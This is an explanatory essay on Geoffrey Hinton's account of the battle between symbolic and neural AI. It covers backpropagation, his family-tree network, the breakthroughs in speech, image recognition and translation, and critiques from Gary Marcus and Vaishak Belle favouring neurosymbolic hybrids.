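# Geoffrey Hinton's contrast between logic-inspired and biologically-inspired AI

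## The two paradigms and how Hinton has stated the contrast

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on artificial neural networks. These programs consist of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells, and improve at a task by adjusting the connections between the units. Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. For much of Hinton's career, though, the leading researchers wrote knowledge down as expressions in a formal language and had the computer reason from them by rules, an approach called symbolic AI.

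Since at least 2017, Hinton has opened lectures by presenting these two traditions as rival views of what intelligence is. He builds on this comparison to claim that the neural side won and, in recent years, to warn that digital intelligence may overtake biological intelligence.

Hinton's most compact statement of the contrast is on a slide titled "The sixty year battle for the soul of AI", in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. The slide gives the "essence of intelligence" as "using symbolic rules to manipulate symbolic expressions" in the logic-inspired approach, and as learning how strong each connection in a neural network should be in the biologically-inspired approach. The slides are undated, but Hinton almost certainly presented them to the University of Toronto's Governing Council in the fall of 2017. The council's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Governing Council of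 October 26, 2017* (2017) list a presentation by Hinton on the Vector Institute, then a new center for machine learning in Toronto, and paraphrase both definitions in nearly the words of the slide.

Hinton compared the two paradigms at greater length in his 2019 Turing Award lecture, which circulates in transcript as *Hinton, Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*. He said they differ on four points.

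| | Logic-inspired | Biologically-inspired |
|---|---|---|
| Essence of intelligence | Reasoning, by applying symbolic rules to symbolic expressions | Learning the connection strengths of a neural network |
| What to study first | Reasoning | Learning and perception |
| Internal representation | Symbolic expressions in a specially invented language | Large vectors (lists of numbers) of neural activity, with all their structure learned from data |
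| How to make a computer do a task | Work out the solution and program it | Show the computer examples of inputs and outputs |

Hinton told the audience that these were "caricatures", meant to show how different the positions are. The simplification is most obvious in the last row. Someone still has to program a neural network, but the programmer writes one general-purpose learning procedure and reuses it for every task. The other method, which Hinton teasingly called "intelligent design", requires a person to solve each task first.

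In *UTCAA Lecture*, a talk to University of Toronto alumni, Hinton (2018) used sorting a list as an example. A programmer might tell the computer to find the largest item, put it at the top, find the next largest, put it underneath, and so on. A neural network is instead given pairs of unsorted and sorted lists and has to learn the pattern. By Hinton's account, neither method is better for every task. He conceded that sorting is difficult to do with a neural network, but researchers tried for some fifty years to write a program that turns a photograph's pixels into a caption and made little progress, while learning from examples eventually worked quite well.

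### Symbols, neurons and weights

In Hinton's usage, a symbol is a token whose only relevant property is whether it is the same as another token or different from it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave this definition in *Deep learning*, a review article in *Nature*, and Hinton repeated it years later in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. To reason with symbols, a program has to match them to the variables in a rule, such as "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". A program that stores the expressions parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Bob, Cleo) can set x to Ann, y to Bob and z to Cleo, and derive grandparent(Ann, Cleo). It needs no information about Bob except that the same token appears in both expressions.

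That indifference to content makes logic reliable, but Hinton regards it as the weakness of the whole approach. He told the alumni that Wednesday and Friday mean much the same sort of thing, but in a symbolic system they are just two distinct tokens. A neural language network also starts with symbols. It receives each of N possible words as a list of N numbers, with a 1 in the place reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else. Any two different words are the same distance apart (√2), so Wednesday is no closer to Friday than to "giraffe". The network's first layer then replaces this list with a feature vector, a list of learned numbers in which similar words get similar values.

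What the network does with those numbers depends on its neurons. An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength of that particular connection, and adds up the results. In the type that Hinton usually describes, the rectified linear neuron, the output equals this sum if the sum is above a threshold and is zero otherwise. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a threshold of zero, the output is

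y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

Suppose a network has learned the feature vector (0.9, 0.2) for Tuesday, (0.9, 0.3) for Thursday and (0.1, 0.8) for "giraffe", and a neuron has the weights 1 and −1. Its output is 0.7 for Tuesday, 0.6 for Thursday and 0 for "giraffe". (The numbers are invented, and real vectors are far longer.) The two weekdays affect the rest of the network in almost the same way, so what it learns about one largely applies to the other. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton named this automatic generalization as the main advantage of vectors over symbols.

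Engineers arrange such neurons in layers, each feeding the next. Inputs such as pixel brightness enter the first layer, and the neurons in the last layer give the answer, perhaps one for "cat" and one for "dog". The weights determine which feature of the input each neuron in between responds to, so learning the weights means learning the features. The hard part is finding good values for millions of weights that start out random.

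Hinton usually begins with a bad method. Pick one weight, change it slightly, run a set of examples through the network, and keep the change if the answers improve. This works, but every weight needs its own round of tests. Backpropagation gets the same information by calculation. Since all the weights are inside the computer, the program can compute how a small change in each of them would alter the error, for all of them at once. It runs an example forward through the layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and sends an error signal back. In symbols, let E be the error, xᵢ the output of neuron i, and δⱼ the rate at which E changes with the total input to neuron j. The effect of the weight wᵢⱼ, on the connection from i to j, is then

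∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = xᵢ δⱼ.

At the output layer, the program calculates δ directly from the difference between the network's answer and the correct one. For an earlier neuron i that is switched on, δᵢ is the sum of wᵢⱼδⱼ over all the neurons j that it feeds; if neuron i is switched off, δᵢ is zero. The program can therefore work backward one layer at a time, then change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In practice it does this after each small batch of examples, which researchers call stochastic gradient descent.

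Hinton estimated that the gain over the one-at-a-time method is about a millionfold for a network with a million weights. He also compared this with evolution when speaking to the alumni. Evolution is limited to the slow method because the effect of a changed gene depends on how the whole animal develops and on its surroundings, so it can't be computed in advance.

"Biologically-inspired" describes where the idea came from and does not mean that brains work this way. Hinton calls the artificial neuron a gross idealization. In the Turing lecture, he said that the networks then dominant in image recognition did not recognize objects as people do, because they relied more on texture and color and neglected the geometry of an object's parts.

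### The contest as Hinton tells it

Hinton's 2017 slides follow the two definitions with a list of "highlights of the battle" from 1955 to 2015. According to the list, symbolic AI wiped out neural networks in the 1960s, when they had only one layer of features. Hinton explained in the Turing lecture that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had found an efficient way for a network to learn how much weight to give each feature, but not a way for it to learn the features themselves. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such networks could not do some fairly simple things and, by Hinton's account, strongly implied that adding layers would not help. Funding and interest went elsewhere. Hinton was a graduate student in the following decade, and in an interview for the University of Edinburgh he remembered shouting matches with a supervisor who thought neural networks were the wrong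 approach. He repeatedly promised to switch to symbolic AI if he could not make them work in six months, and each time he needed six more months.

In the 1980s, several groups developed backpropagation, which finally let networks learn many layers of features. On the slide, Hinton sums up the result as "lots of hype plus a few real applications". In the 1990s, other machine-learning methods did better on the modest data sets of the time, and Hinton says neural networks were "wiped out again". The last entry covers 2009 to 2015, when deep networks (those with many layers) began to work very well in speech recognition, image recognition and translation, and the large technology companies "all bet the farm" on them. Hinton credits this success mostly to faster computers and larger data sets, and less to technical improvements in the networks.

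Hinton took part in the history he describes, and one episode fits poorly into a contest between two sides. The methods that displaced neural networks in the 1990s, such as support vector machines, also learn from examples, and symbolic AI had little to do with the change.

### How the wording has changed

Hinton has described the logic-inspired paradigm in almost the same way for ten years, always as rules applied to symbols. His description of the biologically-inspired paradigm has changed, and so has his tone.

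The label "logic-inspired" is older than the battle slide. LeCun and colleagues used it in 2015, but they paired it with "neural-network-inspired", wrote of paradigms for cognition where Hinton later spoke of AI, and treated internal representation as the core of the dispute. In *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk*, a March 2017 address at a University of Toronto event for entrepreneurs, Hinton (2017) compared programming with showing examples, and symbolic expressions with vectors. By October of that year, he was presenting the contrast as a battle and giving each side its own "essence of intelligence".

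Hinton stated the contrast most combatively in his 2018 alumni lecture, where he spoke of two "ideologies". He said believers in logic thought that manipulating symbols was the only way anything could be intelligent, and did not regard this as an empirical claim. He called his own side "equally ideological". In his Turing lecture a year later, he described two camps and said "the good guys won", but immediately added that neural networks could not yet explain reasoning. This did not trouble him, because he thinks reasoning develops last, on top of perception and much else, so researchers will not understand it until they understand the rest. This is a reasonable argument about the order of research, but it gives less support to the slide's larger claim, because reasoning could develop late and still be essential.

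In the 2021 article, which is calmer, Bengio and colleagues changed "biologically-inspired" to "brain-inspired" and described the essence of intelligence in that paradigm as learning representations from data by changing connection strengths. They acknowledged that both paradigms involve hand design, of expressions and rules of inference in the logic-inspired paradigm and of rules for changing the connections in the brain-inspired one, though the latter rules may instead be evolved. They suggested that people reason primarily by quick, intuitive analogy and that step-by-step logic developed much later. They wrote that using neural networks for step-by-step tasks was still in its infancy.

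Hinton drew the same division at the Nobel banquet, which Matti (2024) dates to December 10. According to the text in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, he told the guests that the new form of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". This remark about the systems of 2024 is a narrower claim than the one on the 2017 slide, since it credits neural networks with one kind of thinking and does not address the essence of intelligence.

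By 2025 Hinton was also incorporating part of the rival view. His abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), given on June 2, sets out two theories of what a word means. One holds that the meaning is a set of active features, which suits a neural network. The other holds that it lies in the word's relations to other words, which is close to what the 2021 article had attributed to the logic-inspired paradigm. Hinton argued that a tiny language model he built in 1985 had already united the two theories by learning features for each word and how those features interact to predict the next word. In the University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton's lecture on AI* (2025), attendees recall that he still began with two schools of thought, one about rules for manipulating symbols and the other about learning. In an interview with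 the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he put the dispute in the past tense, describing two approaches to AI "during the last century", with almost everybody on the side of logic.

### A second contrast, between digital and analog

In 2023 Hinton gave talks titled "Two Paths to Intelligence", which drew a different contrast from the one between logic-inspired and biologically-inspired AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced one for May 25, and the abstract in its *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) compares two kinds of hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but they can run exactly the same computation on physically different machines. Analog hardware could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but what it learned would be tied to that device. Hinton calls this second option mortal computation.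 Two months later, his keynote to computational linguists, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), discussed the differences between digital and biological intelligences.

Both of these paths involve learning, so both fall within the biologically-inspired paradigm. A program that proves theorems by hand-written rules is logic-inspired and digital. A chatbot is also digital, but it is biologically-inspired because it learns by changing its connections. A brain also learns by changing its connections, but it is not digital, and nobody can copy its connection strengths into another brain. The word "biological" therefore includes chatbots when the contrast is between logic and learning, but refers to what chatbots may replace when the contrast is between digital machines and brains. Someone who confuses the two contrasts could take the defeat of symbolic AI as evidence that digital machines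 are better than brains, which the contest between logic and learning did not test.

The two contrasts are easy to confuse because Hinton now presents both in one lecture. He gave the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) on February 19 under the title "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", and has used the title repeatedly since. A blogger's notes on a talk of the same name, *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), reproduce its overview slide. The slide lists "Symbolic vs. neural" first and the difference between digital and analog networks last, with whether chatbots understand and what threats AI poses in between.

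## Hinton's case that the neural paradigm won

Hinton gives two arguments that the neural paradigm won. The first is that learned vectors represent meaning better than symbols do. The second is that between 2009 and 2014, neural networks overtook the best existing systems in speech recognition, object recognition and translation.

### What vectors gain over symbols

The argument about representation relies on automatic generalization, which lets a network apply what it learns about Tuesday to Thursday. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, a network represents concepts as vectors and captures the relationships between them in weight matrices, which are tables of the weights from one group of neurons to the next. Multiplying similar vectors by the same matrix gives similar results.

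A small invented example shows how this works during learning. Suppose a network must predict what kind of word comes next. It has two output neurons, and the first should give 1 before a part of the day, the second before a part of an animal. The feature vectors are the same as before: (0.9, 0.2) for Tuesday, (0.9, 0.3) for Thursday and (0.1, 0.8) for "giraffe". Each output yⱼ equals w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂, and all four weights start at zero. After each example, the program compares the output with the desired output dⱼ and changes each weight by

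Δwᵢⱼ = (dⱼ − yⱼ)xᵢ.

The network sees only two examples, "Tuesday morning" and then "giraffe neck". Its weight matrix is now:

| | From x₁ | From x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To "part of the day" | 0.875 | 0 |
| To "part of an animal" | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For Thursday, the first output is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3, or about 0.79, and the second is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.33. The network predicts a part of the day even though no training example included Thursday. If each word had its own input, the first example would have changed only Tuesday's weights, and both outputs for Thursday would still be zero.

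A symbolic program can generalize too, but only if someone has told it that both words are weekdays and has written its rules for weekdays in general. Hinton argues that vectors make this unnecessary. He also thinks they explain judgments that logic can't. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton asks which is less absurd, that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. He says most men in our culture immediately pick the first. They don't reach this answer by reasoning, but it is easy to explain if their features for "dog" overlap more with those for "man".

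### The family-tree network

The weekday example assumes that somebody has already found good vectors. In early demonstrations of this kind of generalization, the experimenter supplied them by choosing similar patterns for similar concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed that a network could learn the patterns itself. That network is the tiny language model he now dates to 1985.

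The data came from two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Hinton wrote the facts about them as 104 triples, such as "Colin has-father James", using 12 relationships, including father and niece. Many of the triples follow from others. In his course lecture *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton points out that if Colin has father James and mother Victoria, then James has wife Victoria, at least in families this simple. Symbolic AI would state that inference as a rule. The network had to capture such regularities in its weights as it learned to predict the third term of a triple from the first two.

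It had five layers, whose sizes Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, also give:

1. The input layer had 24 neurons for people and 12 for relationships. To ask who Colin's aunts are, Hinton switched on the neuron for Colin and the one for "has-aunt". Any two people were equally different at this stage, as symbols are.
2. The next layer had six neurons for the person and six for the relationship. Six neurons are too few to give each of the 24 people one of their own, so the network had to describe people by features that they share.
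3. A central layer of 12 neurons combined the features of the person with those of the relationship.
4. Another six neurons represented features of the answer.
5. The output layer had one neuron for each of the 24 people. For Colin's aunts, the neurons for Margaret and Jennifer should both come on.

Hinton withheld four triples and trained the network on the other 100, going through them 1,500 times. It then answered all 100 correctly. He did this twice, from different random starting weights, and tested the network on the four triples it had not seen. It got all four right the first time and three the second. (Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the perfect score.)

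The network was small enough for Hinton to see what each neuron had learned. One of the six neurons for people mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information. Most of the six neurons ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had similar vectors, and facts about one family helped the network with the other. None of the six encoded a person's sex. Hinton thinks this is probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so encoding the person's sex would have been redundant. One of the neurons for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer.

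Features like these allow what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old, and the relationship holds between people of the same age, then the second person is old. Each micro-inference applies to many triples, and several together can identify the answer.

Seven correct answers out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people, but eight questions is a very small test, and the network generalized poorly when many triples were missing from its training. The experiment does show that learning to predict symbols can produce useful features that nobody put in. Hinton also showed that the network wasn't relying on which names occurred together. In each test, the person in the question had never appeared with the right answer during training, only with other answers, so relying on simple correlation would have led to a wrong answer.

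### From features to understanding

In 1986, Hinton connected the network to the two theories of meaning, as relations and as features. Features explain why some concepts are similar, but he acknowledged that the feature theory did little to explain structured reasoning, where several concepts play different roles. The network combines the theories by using features to produce the relationships. It works out who Colin's aunts are each time from the features of "Colin" and "has-aunt", rather than storing a sentence about them. In the abstract of his 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol, Hinton called today's large language models descendants of this network and by far the best available model of how people understand language.

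The family-tree network always gave Colin the same six features, but the meaning of an ordinary word depends on the words around it. The network's descendants, modern language models, are transformers, which revise each word's vector at every layer. They compare the vector with those of other words and mix in information from them, giving the best matches the most weight. In *Hinton, Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*, Hinton gives the example of "may", whose first vector is a compromise between the verb and the month. If "13th" is next to it, the vector moves toward the month.

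In an April 2025 talk reported by the Perimeter Institute, Hinton described the same process by comparing words to Lego blocks in a thousand dimensions, with many hands, that change shape as they take hold of one another. Most people who hear "she scrummed him with the frying pan" have a good idea of what happened, because the other words shape the meaning of the unfamiliar one. Finding a set of shapes that fit together, Hinton said, "is what it is to understand the meaning of a sentence".

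Critics object that predicting words is not understanding them. The best-known version of this objection comes from the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. On this view, a model trained only on text learns which words tend to go together but has no access to what they refer to, so its fluent answers show only that it has seen a great deal of text.

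Hinton told Mounk that the critics have the wrong kind of statistics in mind. One way to predict the next word is to look up "fish and" in a table of common phrases and find that "chips" often follows. That requires no understanding, but it predicts rather badly. To predict as well as possible, a system has to use everything the earlier words imply. If they form a question, the next word begins the answer, and a system that doesn't understand the question will have trouble predicting that word. Hinton concludes that training a model to predict well forces it to understand.

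This is a good answer to the claim that language models are phrase tables, and the family-tree network supports it, since it predicted correctly where co-occurrence was misleading. The answer is less decisive against the point about reference. The network learned which people belong to the same generation without any contact with people, and whether it therefore knows what a generation is depends on what one requires of knowledge. Hinton was more cautious about this in 1986. He proposed describing a neuron by the set of people who switch it on, to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". He later defined understanding as a good fit between features, which implies that the models do understand. A critic who thinks that understanding requires a link to the world would reject that definition, and better prediction alone would not change the critic's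 mind.

Hinton sometimes argues for his account of meaning and for machine consciousness together, but one can accept the first without the second. At a Toronto event in June 2025, he said that language models can have subjective experience. His former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed on stage and rated them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", according to Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

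Hinton also cites language models as evidence against the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that much of our knowledge of grammar is innate. The models start with no knowledge of language and learn grammar very well from text alone. This shows that not every learner needs innate grammar, but children may still need it because they learn from far less data. Hinton told Mounk that the largest models train on trillions of examples, while a person lives for only about two billion seconds.

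### Speech, images and translation

Engineers needed evidence that the networks worked, and Hinton's first major example is from 2009, when two of his graduate students trained a network to recognize phones, the individual sounds of speech. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, with 462 speakers for training and 24 others for the final test. The network received 11 overlapping 25-millisecond slices of sound and estimated which part of which phone the middle slice came from. The best version had four layers of 2,048 neurons and a smaller fifth layer. Before using any labels, the researchers trained the layers one at a time, each to model the activity in the layer below, which gave backpropagation a better starting point than random weights.

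The network got 23.0% of the phones wrong, against 24.4% for the best earlier method. Hinton has always described this as a slight improvement, but he thought it important because a first attempt by two students had beaten methods that took 30 years to develop. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* soon reduced the error to 20.5%. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) moved from the laboratory collection to spoken searches on Microsoft's Bing. Their system's sentence accuracy was 5.8 percentage points higher than that of one version of the standard system and 9.2 points higher than that of another. By 2012 Google had put a version of the Toronto system into Android phones.

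The result in object recognition was much more one-sided. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to, and the error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. ImageNet (2012) lists an error of 16.4% for the network that Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with him, and 15.3% for a version with extra training data. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. The network was ahead in nearly all categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes a network with 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers, trained on 1.2 million images. Hinton says that the leaders of the field admitted they had been wrong and switched to neural networks within a year.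 By 2015 such networks had reduced the error to about 5%.

Hinton considers translation the decisive example against symbolic AI. In 2014 researchers at Google and in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal introduced translation systems made of two networks. An encoder reads a sentence one word at a time and turns it into a single large vector, which Hinton calls a thought vector. A decoder then turns the vector into a sentence in another language. Researchers soon added attention, which lets the decoder look back at particular words of the original as it writes. Hinton said the first version "sort of worked" and that later ones worked very well.

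He called this "the final nail in the coffin" because translation should have been the ideal task for symbolic AI. Both the input and the output are symbols, so symbolic expressions would seem the natural intermediate step, but big vectors turned out to work best. Unlike the speech and image results, this one directly concerns the dispute about internal representation, which makes it the strongest of the three for Hinton's purposes.

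### Why success took so long

Backpropagation was more than 20 years old by then, so Hinton has to explain why it had not won earlier. He told Mounk that neural networks at one point read the amounts on about 10% of the checks in North America. But they failed to recognize real objects in photographs. Believers in symbolic AI explained this by saying that a network that improves by small steps from random weights will get stuck, like a climber who only goes uphill and ends up on a foothill. Rumelhart and colleagues had already reported in 1986 that this very rarely happened in their experiments, and later work with larger networks confirmed it.

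Hinton attributes the success of neural networks to scale. He said it would have been embarrassing in the 1980s to ask for a thousand times as much data and computing power, and the amount needed was closer to a million times as much. The computing power came from graphics chips made for video games. The data came from the web, but images also needed labels, and he gives much of the credit to Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet database. Text needs no labels because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word.

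Hinton also credits technical improvements such as training the layers one at a time, randomly switching off neurons during training, and the rectified linear neuron. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) wrote that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms had been adequate two decades earlier. Hinton still regards computing power as the deciding factor. If he is right, the long wait for neural networks to succeed is weaker evidence against them than it seemed at the time. The importance of computing power also suggests that they have an advantage over hand-written knowledge, because a faster computer can train a larger network but can't write the rules that a symbolic program lacks.

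### Which systems lost

In these results, neural networks beat their competitors, but few of those competitors were logic-inspired. In speech recognition, the standard system combined hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states, with Gaussian mixtures, which estimate how well each state matches the sound. Both are statistical and learn from data. Hinton and colleagues wrote that the field's biggest single advance had been a way to train such models, nearly four decades earlier. People had designed the features these models used, with formulas that reduce the sound wave to a few informative numbers. On TIMIT, all the earlier methods that Mohamed and colleagues compared with their own were statistical or neural, including a recurrent neural network with an error of 26.1%.

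The winning network itself relied on more than learning. It received the same kind of hand-designed features as the competing systems, and a conventional search procedure turned its estimates into a sequence using statistics on which phones follow each other.

The runner-up in the ImageNet competition also learned from examples. It described each image with several sets of hand-designed features, such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges around selected points, and combined the scores of classifiers that used them. This method is closer to Rosenblatt's networks of the 1960s, which learned how to weight features that someone else had chosen, than to a program that reasons by rules. Krizhevsky and colleagues won by having their network learn the features too. An anecdote in Hinton's Turing lecture suggests that learning the features was what divided the field. A few years earlier,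 the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, although their system beat the best existing ones. One reviewer complained that the system revealed nothing about vision because everything in it was learned.

Even in translation, the leading systems of the early 2010s were statistical. They learned from large collections of translated text which phrases correspond and how likely each combination is. These systems manipulated words and phrases as symbols, so the fact that neural networks outperformed them supports Hinton's claim about vectors. But they did not reason by logical rules, and statistical methods had already displaced most rule-based systems.

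The three results therefore favor learned features over hand-designed ones more directly than they favor learning over logic. Hinton could fairly answer that statistical methods, which also learn from data, had already displaced symbolic AI in these fields. Hand-written rules were defeated first and hand-designed features later, but his story of two camps treats the two defeats as one. Together they are strong evidence that learning is the better way to build systems that perceive and translate. Neither tested the logic-inspired paradigm on reasoning, the ability its proponents regard as essential.

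In 2019, Hinton qualified his claim of victory, saying it was "not over yet" because neural networks still had to explain reasoning. He did not expect symbolic AI to fill this gap, and called reasoning with bare symbols "hopeless" because the symbols have no content. In 2021, before the reasoning models of the mid-2020s, he, Bengio and LeCun wrote that scaling up alone would not overcome the deficiencies of deep learning. They wanted networks that still computed with vectors but could do what symbolic AI had aimed to do, including handling abstract variables and breaking knowledge into pieces that recombine in a sequence of steps.

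## Objections from defenders of symbols and from the historical record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, agrees with Hinton that neural networks are the better tool for perception. But he has argued since the 1990s that reasoning also needs symbols, and that AI should therefore combine neural networks with symbols. Hinton rejects such hybrid systems, which supporters also call neurosymbolic.

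### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically. A symbol is only a code, such as the binary number 01000001 for the letter A. Algebra adds variables, operations, and bindings that assign values to variables. Given x = y + 2 and the binding y = 12, a program computes x = 14, and the same operation works for any other number. Marcus cares most about this generality, which extends to instances unlike any the program has processed before.

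Neural networks generalize by similarity instead, which works for Tuesday and Thursday but can fail when a new case has no similar precedent. Marcus's standard example, from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), is a network that has to repeat a number. Suppose it has four inputs and four outputs, one for each digit of a binary number, and learns by the same rule as the weekday network, Δw = (d − y)x, with all weights starting at zero. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0. The network soon learns to copy the first three digits. But the last input is always 0 and the last output is correct from the start, so the weights connected to either one never change. Given 7 (0111), the network answers 6 (0110), whereas a one-line program that copies its input would answer 7.

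A designer could fix the network by making every position use the same weight, but that builds in the assumption that all digits should be treated the same way. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, made a similar point about LeCun's image-recognition networks, which get much of their efficiency from a built-in constraint. The digit example shows that a network can fit its training examples perfectly without learning the rule behind them, though it does not prove that every network will fail in this way.

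Marcus wants to use both methods. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he credited deep learning with raising the standard for learning from large data sets, and symbol manipulation with setting the standard for handling abstractions. His favorite example of a successful hybrid is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its neural networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A conventional search program used both to explore a tree of moves and replies, following the most promising branches furthest. Tree search dates from the 1950s, and Marcus argues that neither it nor deep learning could have mastered Go alone.

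He also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. That was a real defeat for the networks of the time, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones that followed.

### Belle's defense of logic

Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, defends logic in particular. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle argues that critics usually have only classical logic in mind, where every statement is either true or false. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "Ann is tall" can have any truth value between 0 and 1, and "A and B" gets the smaller of the values of A and B. Neural networks can also produce outputs between 0 and 1, so a formula can use them directly as truth values.

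Other systems combine logic with probability. In one of Belle's examples, a program in the language ProbLog specifies that one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with 0.6, and that "two heads" follows if both do. The interpreter adds up the probabilities of every case where the conclusion holds, here just one, and gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Other logics deal with real numbers or allow new information to overturn a conclusion, as when somebody assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin.

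LeCun has raised a more technical objection. Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights, and a statement that flips from true to false does not change smoothly. Belle calls this view uninformed, because researchers can turn a logical rule into a smooth penalty. Suppose a network gives a probability p that a photograph shows a cat and q that it shows a dog, and the rule is that exactly one of these is true. If the program treats the two as independent, the probability of satisfying the rule is

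P = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

and the penalty is −ln P. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, P is 0.74 and the penalty about 0.30. If q falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.20. Backpropagation can therefore train the network to respect the rule.

Belle is right that logic and learning are compatible, but somebody still has to write the rule, and writing rules by hand is much of what Hinton dislikes about symbolic AI. The penalty also only discourages violations, and Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that a network may still break such rules after training.

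Belle goes too far in claiming that proponents of symbolic AI never explicitly said that minds contain symbols. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proposed that symbol-manipulating systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, in people as well as machines. Hinton's definition of the logic-inspired paradigm describes their position fairly, though not Belle's.

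### Hinton's rejection of hybrids

Hinton's opposition to hybrids follows from his view of thought. In his 2017 slides, he wrote that a thought is a large pattern of neural activity, nothing like a symbolic expression, and that people refer to the pattern with words that cause it or that it causes. In Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he says that believers in symbolic AI make "a very naive mistake" when they see symbols going in and coming out and conclude that there must be symbols in between.

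He made a similar argument in a 2015 talk at a Stanford symposium, titled "Aetherial Symbols". The aether was a substance physicists once thought light needed to travel through space. Marcus's July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, quotes Hinton as saying that the classical view of symbols was as incorrect as the belief in the aether. Marcus also spoke at the symposium, but he is hardly a neutral witness. Notes on the event, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Integrating Symbolic and Neural Approaches* (2016), mention only that Hinton compared fast associative memory with the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory. Marcus thought Hinton's own proposal resembled a neural version of a stack, a symbolic memory that returns the most recent item first. He recalls that when he asked about this during the coffee break, Hinton told him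 to go away.

Marcus also reports that Hinton told European Union leaders that any further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. The occasion is uncertain, because in his 2025 essay Marcus says Hinton made a similar remark to a G7 audience in 2018. But Hinton clearly held this opinion, since he told Ford, "I don't believe hybrid systems are the answer." He compared supporters of hybrid systems to carmakers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. He said these supporters wanted deep learning as "a kind of low-level servant" for their symbolic reasoning.

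The analogy doesn't explain why a combination should fail, and real hybrid cars work well. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a better argument in 2019, when he observed that methods relying on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that improve with more computing power. Scientific American quotes his view that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But Sutton's original essay named two general methods that benefit from computing power, learning and search. AlphaGo's tree search is symbolic in Marcus's sense and is also the kind of method Sutton recommends, so his argument counts against hand-written knowledge more than against symbolic procedures.

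Hinton used to be more interested in reconciling neural networks with symbols. In 1990 he edited a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on "Connectionist Symbol Processing" (connectionism is an older name for neural-network research). It included David Touretzky's paper on BoltzCONS, a neural network that creates and manipulates composite symbol structures. Marcus thinks Hinton was on the right track then and regrets that he abandoned the project.

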